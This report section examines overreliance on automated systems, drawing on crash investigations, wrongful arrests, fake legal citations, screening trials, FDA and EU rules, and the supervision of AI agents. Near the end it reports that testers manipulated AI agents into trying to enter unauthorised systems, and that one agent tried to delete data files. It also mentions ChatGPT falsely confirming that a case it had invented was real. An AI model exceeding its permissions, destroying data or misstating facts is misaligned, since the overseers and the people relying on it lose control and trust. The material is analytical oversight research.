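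The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, examined many more crashes in less detail. It summarised its engineering analysis of Autopilot, known by the number EA22-002, in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). The agency reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, because it lacked data, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off, or the crash was unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

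- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was low, for instance on a wet surface.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The first group comes closest to this report's definition of overreliance. The accidental switch-offs are better described as mode confusion, in which the driver believes the system is still steering. The remedy for these is a clearer signal, since watching the road more closely might not show the driver whether the system is on. Across all the crashes, NHTSA found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. It blamed a mismatch between Autopilot's weak checks on the driver and the large share of the driving it took over, which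 encouraged drivers to trust it.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and changed Autopilot's warnings through a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update worked. According to the agency's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), it had already identified 20 crashes in updated cars. Part of the remedy applied only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) quoted the agency's finding that, with the cabin camera covered, testers could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

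By late January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure counts installations and doesn't measure whether drivers now watch the road. It is unclear whether the agency has finished its second inquiry.

In April 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a junction in the Florida Keys while its driver reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked car, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal civil jury in Miami divided the blame, as most of the accident findings do, and put a third of it on Tesla. The award against the company came to about $243 million, mostly punitive damages. The plaintiffs argue that Tesla had misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames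 the driver's recklessness and was still asking an appeal court in November to set the verdict aside (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

### Arrests after face-recognition matches

Detectives usually have days to check a face-recognition match, far longer than the seconds a driver has to notice an error, but some have still arrested the wrong person.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had compared a blurred still from the shop's camera with a database of photographs and returned an old driving-licence picture of him. The printout carried a warning that the result was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. Detectives put the picture in a photo line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video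 but had not seen the theft in person. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody.

The line-up was not an independent check on the software, which had already searched the database for the face that most resembled the thief's. A witness choosing among six photographs will tend to pick that face whether or not the person is guilty. The radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues made a related mistake when they treated an AI's prediction as independent evidence. A rule requiring a second person to confirm a match, such as the EU's for remote biometric identification, helps most if that person has other evidence.

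In several wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition matches, other evidence was available. In 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a match and a line-up. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and that his phone's location data placed him miles away. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests after matches in the United States, and found that police had often skipped basic steps such as checking an alibi.

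In these cases, the software clearly identified the wrong person and police acted on the match. Automation bias is harder to separate from ordinary poor detective work, since witnesses also pick innocent people from line-ups when no software is involved. In its 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

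### Invented citations in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline, a lawyer filed a brief in 2023 that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. He later explained that he had thought the chatbot was a kind of search engine. Lawyers can check a citation in minutes in databases they already use, but when he doubted one of the cases, he asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it said yes. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions. The judge fined the plaintiff's lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had stood by the cases after others questioned them.

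The error was easy to catch, but the output gave the lawyer little reason to check. An invented case comes with party names, a court, a year and a volume number in the correct form. Lawyers learn to treat those details as signs that somebody looked the case up, but in a language model's output they don't show that. The lawyer also relied on the same system to check its own answer, so the check was not independent.

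AI errors were still reaching courts after two years of publicity about the problem. In June 2025 the High Court in London dealt with a claim against Qatar National Bank in which 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The solicitor had not used AI himself but had relied on research his client did with it. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that staff in their chambers had used AI tools to draft faulty rulings, which the judges had since withdrawn. The people who could have caught the errors in these cases included lawyers, clerks and judges.

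The false citation cases tie the error to overreliance more firmly than any others here, because the cited decisions do not exist and most of the people involved have admitted how they came to cite them. The harm is usually smaller than in the other cases because an opponent or a judge notices the error, and it consists of extra costs, delay, and sanctions for the lawyer. A client may lose much more if a good argument is rejected along with the false citations.

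### The Post Office and Horizon

Courts can rely too much on software that involves no AI. From 1999, the British Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches as small businesses, began to see shortfalls they could not explain, and their contracts made them responsible for missing money. Over about 16 years, British courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that involved Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

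The Post Office's investigators and lawyers relied on the figures, and then so did magistrates, judges and juries. The sub-postmasters did not rely on them, since they had noticed that something was wrong, and many called the helpline to say so. But they could not inspect the system, and Fujitsu held the records of its known errors.

English law made matters worse. Until 1999, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule as Horizon was being introduced, and courts went back to presuming that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant therefore needed evidence that only the other side held. The presumption works like automation bias, because courts accept the system's output until somebody proves it wrong.

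In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause apparent shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

Overreliance explains only part of the harm. The Court of Appeal found that the Post Office had known of serious questions about Horizon's reliability and had failed to investigate or disclose them. Juries that never heard of the bugs relied too much on the software, but the Post Office's silence was worse, and no improvement to the screens in the branches would have prevented it.

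### When overreliance is the wrong diagnosis

The Horizon case shows how easily other failures can be labelled overreliance. Overreliance requires that someone accepted a wrong output and could have done otherwise. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, faulty sensor data led flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots fought it. Before the first crash, Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Calling this overreliance would shift blame from the system's designers to the pilots who were trying to override it.

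In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government calculated welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income across fortnights. This method was wrong for anyone with irregular earnings. The government also removed most of the checks its staff used to do and left recipients to disprove the debts. Officials arguably relied too much on the formula, but a better interface would not have helped because no reviewer was there to use it.

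Two current investigations of Tesla raise the same issue. *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that NHTSA was examining nine crashes in fog and other poor conditions in which the company's Full Self-Driving software, also a Level 2 system, did not quickly alert drivers to take control. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) describes a separate inquiry into cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, in which many drivers reported that the car had given no warning before it behaved erratically. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times. Whether they had time to do so has to be determined for each crash.

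A crash that first appears to be caused by automation may have had little to do with it. In June 2026, a Tesla in Texas ran into a house and killed a woman inside. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, which suggests that the self-driving feature was not to blame (Associated Press, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026).

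### Why incident counts cannot give a rate

The rate of overreliance is the share of wrong outputs that people follow. Incident reports include some of the wrong outputs people followed, but not the total number they received. The Mountain View driver corrected his car's swerve at least twice and failed to correct it once. Investigators learned of the earlier corrections only because his death led them to review about two weeks of his commutes.

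Crash counts are incomplete, and they make companies that collect less data look safer. Since 2021, carmakers have had to report serious crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85 percent of the total, and Ford had filed 35. The NTSB attributed much of the gap to how companies learn of crashes. Most of Tesla's reports came from data its cars transmit. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had opened, and the company learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later. It learned of the Philadelphia crash about a month after it happened, when investigators called.

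Calculating a crash rate also requires the distance driven with each system on. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require carmakers to report that distance, and years later it still classed NHTSA's response as unacceptable. The closest thing to a controlled comparison that the NTSB cites is a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. The study compared cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, and found that the Level 2 cars did not have a lower crash rate. The cars were from model years 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer systems.

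Other counts are also incomplete. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of court decisions about AI-invented material, which had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. It cannot include fake citations that nobody noticed, and nobody knows how many lawyers used a chatbot and checked every case. The wrongful arrests that reporters count mostly involve people who were cleared and then found a lawyer or a journalist. These lists show that a kind of harm happens and how, but a hospital or police force can't use them to estimate how often to expect it or whether it is becoming more common per use.

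### A deployment that went well

A randomised trial can show how often harm occurs because it follows everyone enrolled, whereas incident reports cover only people who came to harm. The largest randomised trial of AI in cancer screening is the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Its early results showed that screening with AI found more cancers while radiologists read fewer scans.

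In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, commercial software mainly determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination. It gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also saw the score and, on higher-risk images, marks on suspicious areas.

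The full screening results, published in 2025, showed 338 cancers detected in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per 1,000). False-alarm rates were almost the same, at 1.5 and 1.4 percent.

Finding more cancers does not rule out overreliance, because readers might have found more of the marked cancers and overlooked more of the unmarked ones, as the British readers in the study by Taib and colleagues appeared to do. Some of the overlooked cancers would surface later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000) and 93 in the other group (1.76 per 1,000). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand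 to accept the AI procedure as no worse if the upper end of the interval stayed below 1.20, so it narrowly passed. Screening caught 80.5 percent of all cancers that appeared in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other.

These figures make large-scale harm from overreliance unlikely in this programme. They don't rule out overreliance, because the trial compared two whole procedures and did not measure what readers did when the software was wrong. Some radiologists may have checked low-scoring images less carefully, while the extra detections more than made up for any cancers they missed. The trial also used only one AI product and one make of mammography machine, with fairly experienced readers in one region.

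MASAI differs from the car crashes partly because of the task. A radiologist reads a still image without having to decide within seconds, and checking is the whole job. The software also sent the second reader to the images where a miss was most likely. The researchers monitored safety from the start and analyzed data from the first 80,000 women before continuing, whereas Tesla had no analysis of its drivers' habits to give the investigators.

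### Losing the skill to check

A trial like this measures how people perform with the AI but doesn't test whether they could still do the work without it. A user who loses that skill also loses the ability to catch the AI's errors. In 1983, Bainbridge expected this to happen to plant operators.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the video. The doctors then did some examinations with it and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had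 each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before doctors began using the AI software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The drop of 6 percentage points remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors. If the drop is real, roughly one patient in 17 left with a growth that the same doctors would previously have found.

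The study was observational, and the two periods differed in more than the software. The doctors did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so they may have been more hurried or tired in the second. Even with the software, they found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before it was introduced. Since most trials have found that such software raises detection, something besides lost skill probably changed, such as workload or the mix of patients. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose an ability that took them years to build. Reduced attention, in doctors who had come to expect a marker on the screen, would fit the timing better.

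A randomised experiment from January 2026 avoids the problem of comparing two periods, but it tested how people learn a skill, not how they lose one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half could use a chat-based AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, that half averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill needed to catch an assistant's mistakes. Developers with the assistant finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance.

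Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored far better than those who had it write or repair their code. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may have been the kind who would have scored better anyway.

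## Deciding what people and the system each do

People who have lost the skill to check a system, or who never had it, can't serve as its safeguard. Designers therefore need to settle early which errors they expect people to catch, and whether those people will have a realistic chance of catching them. They can do this in four steps:

1. List the decisions that the product makes or influences.
2. Rate the harm each decision would cause if it were wrong and nobody noticed. Consider how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it.
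3. Ask whether a typical user could detect the error with the time and information available.
4. Choose the human role for each decision.

Suppose a council uses software to process applications for hardship grants. A recommendation to refuse an applicant rests on smaller decisions, such as which payslips to count. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that the output users see often reflects a series of decisions the system has already made. A reviewer who sees only the final recommendation may never learn that the software skipped a payslip.

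### Four levels of human involvement

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's financial market regulators, has a useful scale for the fourth step. The scale is part of a non-binding toolkit for supervisors dated 25 May 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). A bulletin on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, quotes the scale's definitions, and the last column below follows from them.

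| Level | What the system may do | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | Offer output that the person uses or ignores | The output has no effect |
| Human in the loop | Act only if a person approves | The case waits |
| Human on the loop | Act unless a person disapproves | The system acts |
| Human out of the loop | Act without human involvement | The system acts |

An overworked reviewer in the loop causes a backlog that managers will notice, whereas one on the loop lets errors through, possibly without anyone noticing. The drivers in the Autopilot crashes were on the loop, because the car kept steering unless they stepped in.

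The levels describe people's formal powers, not how well they use them. Someone who approves every request is formally in the loop but has no more effect on the decisions than someone out of it. IOSCO warned that overseers may be prone to automation bias. The EDPS recommends that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions.

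For the council, the procedure might give these results:

| Decision | Harm of an uncaught error | Could a reviewer detect it? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder about a missing document | Low, easy to correct | Yes, but it is seldom worth the time | Out of the loop |
| Approve a grant | Moderate, the council loses money | Yes, by reading the payslips | On the loop, with spot checks |
| Refuse a grant | High, a family may go without heating | Yes, in about eight minutes | In the loop |
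| Judge from the wording of a letter whether the applicant is lying | High | No, there is nothing to check the score against | Don't use the software for this |

IOSCO's scale has no level for the last row. When an error would do serious harm and no user could detect it, adding an approval button changes only who takes the blame. The council could give reviewers better evidence or drop the function. If the software's judgements can be tested against known answers, the council could also rely on thorough testing before release. Carmakers rely on such testing for airbags, which must inflate before anyone could approve their use.

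### The FDA's test for decision-support software

The FDA applies the third step, whether a user could detect an error, to software that advises clinicians. In 2016 the US Congress excluded some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

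1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a diagnostic test or a measuring device.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

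Under the fourth criterion, Congress leaves it to clinicians to check the software's advice if they can. Otherwise the software is a device, and the FDA can require its maker to meet device rules, which may include clearance before sale.

To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, identify the data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the software. For each patient, the software should display relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data. The agency warns against information overload and suggests putting the details most important to the decision first.

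Two of the FDA's examples fail on this criterion alone. One program ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The other suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but that doesn't help clinicians judge a single recommendation, and they can't tell what information the program takes from the patient's record or which factors influenced its suggestions.

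These questions are about what the software makes possible, and the FDA generally doesn't require proof that clinicians actually review the basis for a recommendation. It says only that some developers may need usability testing. The physicians who used CORA had sources in front of them and still tended to give up right answers when a source seemed to support a wrong one. Software could therefore meet the FDA's recommendations and still cause overreliance.

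#### Why urgent software fails

Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the fourth criterion, however well it explains itself, because the FDA considers that a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis. A program that searches patient records for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm is therefore a device. The FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of programs that do nearly the same thing:

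| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Remains under FDA oversight |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate care |

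The FDA now also discusses automation bias under this criterion, and states that it increases in urgent situations. The 2022 version discussed it under a different criterion, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a commentary by the American law firm Cooley on the version of 6 January 2026. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explained in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency removed the test for time-critical decisions from the third criterion but still considers it under the fourth. The version of 29 January deleted leftover references to the old position. The new placement makes more sense because urgency has more effect on whether a clinician can check a recommendation than on whether something is a recommendation.

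#### Single recommendations

The FDA has also relaxed its treatment of software that gives a single recommendation. According to Cooley, the agency's lenient approach in 2022 covered only software that offered more than one recommendation. Under the 2026 guidance, software that gives a specific output still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One example is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

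Under the FDA's wording, such software is still legally a device, but the agency has chosen not to enforce its device requirements. A later version of the guidance could reverse that choice. Cooley's description of the software as potentially "non-device" is therefore broader than the FDA's wording. Developers also have to judge whether only one option is appropriate, which gives a company room to decide in its own favour.

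It is hard to predict how this will affect overreliance. Requiring a second option can produce a list padded with implausible alternatives, and clinicians may learn to take the first item. But a single answer gives them nothing to compare. Older research on automation found the worst losses when systems moved from presenting information to selecting an action, which is some reason for caution.

#### The 2004 citation

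The law firm Cooley objects that the FDA cites only one article to support its concern about automation bias, published by the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 2004, before smartphones were common. Cooley adds that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work.

The criticism of the citation is fair. The FDA's only source for its statement that urgency increases automation bias is a 2004 article by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision-support systems. The EDPS supports the same point with a 2017 publication by Cummings that appears to be a reprint of that article, so two regulators may be relying on one source. The experiments with AI advice described earlier did not vary the time available either.

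Even without Cummings, experiments with flight students, radiologists and physicians, most of them more recent, support the existence of automation bias. The FDA's rule has a simpler basis in the statute, which requires that a clinician be able to review the reasons for a recommendation. Someone with 30 seconds to act can't read a summary of clinical studies, whether or not the hurry makes them more trusting. The FDA could defend its position better by citing the newer experiments for automation bias and the wording of the statute for urgency.

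### Rules that fix the human role

Some laws fix the human role in advance. Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act covers remote biometric identification, which identifies people by comparing their faces or other biometric data with a database, usually without their active involvement. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't apply to passport gates that only check whether travellers are who they claim to be.

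The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer catches fewer errors when both tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 in 100 false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 in 100 (0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04). If the second reviewer always makes the same mistakes as the first, the figure stays at 20. It will probably fall somewhere in between when two people compare the same blurred still with the same photograph, or when a junior officer knows that a senior colleague has already agreed. In Skitka's experiment, pairs did no better than people working alone.

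The rule also has a large exception, because EU or national law can waive the requirement for a second person as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police made the known wrongful arrests that followed face-recognition matches, so the exception could remove the protection where people need it most.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The law does not set a number of reviewers. An organisation may make most significant decisions this way, but it must tell the people affected and let them comment, ask for human intervention and contest the result. The rules are stricter for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

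The safeguards that apply therefore depend on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, said in AI guidance that predates the Act that reviewers should assess the system's recommendation instead of applying it routinely. They need the authority and competence to reject it, and should consider all the input data along with factors the system left out. If they nearly always agree with the system and the organisation can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

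This test is more demanding than IOSCO's level names because it depends on what reviewers do. But a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show whether reviewers are careful. If the council's software is right 95 percent of the time, careful reviewers should agree with it in about 95 percent of cases. The council would need other evidence, such as reviewers' results on cases with known errors or notes on what they looked at.

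### When there are more cases than time

Whether a user can detect an error can depend on staffing. Suppose the council has four reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking, and the software processes 600 applications a day. The reviewers have 1,440 minutes between them (4 × 6 × 60), or 2.4 minutes per case. If a proper check takes 8 minutes, they can check only 180 cases a day, or 30 percent.

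The council should set the eight-minute figure by timing careful reviewers, because the time needed depends on the judgement involved. The EDPS points out that confirming a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver is breaking the law. Dividing the available minutes by the number of cases tells managers only how much time they have for each case.

To compare the options, suppose the software recommends refusing 150 of the 600 applications. Across all 600, it makes 15 wrong refusals and 15 wrong approvals. A proper check catches 80 percent of errors and a 2.4-minute check catches 20 percent. These rates are invented, and a real council would have to measure its own.

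| Option | Reviewers needed | Wrong refusals caught, out of 15 | Wrong approvals caught, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 600 in 2.4 minutes each | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Check a random sample of 180 properly | 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Narrow the scope: check every proposed refusal, plus 30 random approvals | 4 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Add ten reviewers and check all 600 properly | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Automate everything and hear appeals | 1 | 4 | 0 |

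The quick check and the random sample catch similar numbers of errors. The quick check catches more only if its success rate is over 30 percent of the proper check's, because it takes 30 percent of the time (2.4 ÷ 8 = 0.30). But the sample also lets the council estimate how often the software is wrong, which the quick check can't do reliably because reviewers miss most of the errors.

Under sampling, about 105 of the 150 refusals would take effect without human review. The council would have to treat those as automated decisions and offer the safeguards British law requires. In the EU, it would also need one of the few legal grounds on which data protection law allows such decisions.

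Under the third option, the software can no longer refuse anyone. Checking all 150 refusals takes 1,200 minutes, which leaves 240 minutes to check 30 approvals. This catches as many wrong refusals as a team of 14 would. Almost all the wrong approvals go through, which makes sense only because the council rated losing money as less serious than leaving a family without heating. If the applications were for gun licences, the council should check the approvals instead.

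Adding staff catches the most errors. It takes 4,800 minutes of checking a day, or 13.3 reviewers, and may cost more than the software saves. The council should know this before it buys the product, because the checks will be weak if it budgets for only four reviewers.

The last row of the table is based on the assumptions that a third of the people wrongly refused will appeal and that the reviewer will correct 80 percent of those errors. One reviewer could hear up to 45 appeals a day. But applicants may not know that the software was wrong, the people in most trouble may be the least able to argue, and nobody appeals against a grant they should not have received. Appeals work better where errors are obvious to those affected and a delay does little harm. Reviewers can also check a sample of decisions to find errors that nobody reports.

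### When an agent needs approval

AI agents make the shortage of time worse because they can take many actions for each one that a person could check. On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulation, published 12 voluntary practices that cover them. The tenth is that human supervision should be proportionate to each application's risk, complexity and autonomy, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek report, also lists the importance of the use and how far people can explain how the system works.

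Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. An agent could then do most of its work without human involvement and seek approval for only a few actions. The June draft gave financial transactions above a certain threshold as an example, according to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026).

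An agent that must ask before paying more than £10,000 could pay £30,000 in four parts without asking, perhaps for an innocent reason such as separate invoices. The bank would have to apply the limit to the total paid to one recipient over a period. Deleting records, changing a customer's address and granting access to another system may each need a separate approval rule, because these actions can do serious harm without moving any money. DIGIT describes a case study in which testers at a large life insurer manipulated agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

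Triggers can also go out of date. The FSB noted that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts, in a passage quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). A research agent that gains the ability to send email counts as a new product under the four-step procedure. In its June draft, the FSB described banks that record which tools each agent can use, and some that "certify" an agent for use only within defined boundaries. It also suggested that a board might prohibit some uses, such as fully automated decisions in critical areas of the business.

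The FSB dropped the draft's idea that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". In the final text, it warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for oversight because managers usually give employees more freedom after a run of good work, but an agent that has handled a thousand invoices well may still fail at the next one for a reason that would not affect a person.

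Even good triggers leave a lot of activity unwatched. The FSB's advice reflects the limits of human review at scale, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. A second AI system can read every action and doesn't get bored, but if it uses the same model as the agent, it may share the agent's blind spots. Somebody also has to notice when the monitor fails, a problem Bainbridge described in 1983 with automatic alarms.

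### Does oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiments with Chen, published a more basic objection in 2022. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, as the evidence on automation bias suggests. As a result, Green argued, the policies make faulty or controversial systems look safe enough to adopt, then let agencies and vendors blame the person who should have caught the error.

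This could happen in the council example. Officials who doubted the software might accept it on hearing that a person reviews every refusal, without asking how much time that person has. The promise of review would then help the system get approved more than it would protect applicants.

Green proposes moving the burden from the individual overseer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the task and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. It could go ahead only after the public had a chance to review that justification.

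The EDPS reaches a similar diagnosis by a different route. It lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed, each with an example:

| Flawed assumption | Example the EDPS gives |
|---|---|
| The system will operate in the conditions its designers expected | A Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky in 2016 |
| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's chatbot missed signs of serious illness, including heart attacks |
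| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists graded mammograms less accurately when AI suggestions were wrong |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a score for the risk of reoffending |
| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 |
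| People and machines do better together | Boeing expected pilots to manage what the 737 MAX's flight-control software could not |
| Overseers have the means to override the system | Polish job advisers had too much work, and some managers discouraged overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | In a study of 220 clinicians, wrong advice with simple explanations made their choice of antidepressants less accurate |
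| Oversight makes up for a system's faults | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge it |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a domestic violence score |
| Overseers are able to do it | The safety driver of an Uber test car was watching a television show when the car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
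| Overseers want to protect the people affected | Staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

The EDPS presents the 737 MAX crashes partly as overreliance, which poorly describes pilots who were fighting the software. Several of the other examples have more to do with management than with the limits of human attention. An organisation can give its overseers authority, training, time and better targets, but it can't train a person to stay alert for months while watching a system that rarely fails.

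The distinction limits Green's first claim, because people do correct a system's errors in some settings. In the studies by Campagner and colleagues, clinicians reading spinal X-rays corrected 86 percent of the errors. The conditions were good, since the clinicians had formed their own opinion first and were making a decision they had trained for. The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues (2024): the overseer needs a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. On this view, oversight can work, but a policy that only requires a person to be present doesn't create these conditions.

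Intentions may be harder to secure than the other three. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A lender's staff might see no reason to reject a biased recommendation, even if they had the time and authority to do so.

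Johann Laux shared many of Green's doubts in a 2023 paper and concluded that overseers need checks of their own, such as collective decisions and limited terms, much as democracies place limits on officials. This is compatible with Green's proposal. Neither Green nor the EDPS wants to remove people altogether, and the EDPS treats oversight as one of several measures. Green's second claim, that oversight can make a poor system acceptable, still stands because it concerns how officials use the promise of oversight. Rather than relying on that promise, the Swedish breast-screening trial tested software and radiologists together, so a health service that adopts the arrangement has evidence about the oversight as well as the software.

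Evidence on how people supervise agents is newer, and the results are mixed. In February 2026, the AI company Anthropic published figures on the use of its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. In IOSCO's terms, many experienced users seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, while continuing to monitor the agent.

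The approvals may be weak evidence that people are checking the agent's actions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones users accepted. It does suggest why users turn the requests off. It also gives some support to Green's argument, since a company could truthfully state that a person approved every action even if that person was approving requests out of habit.

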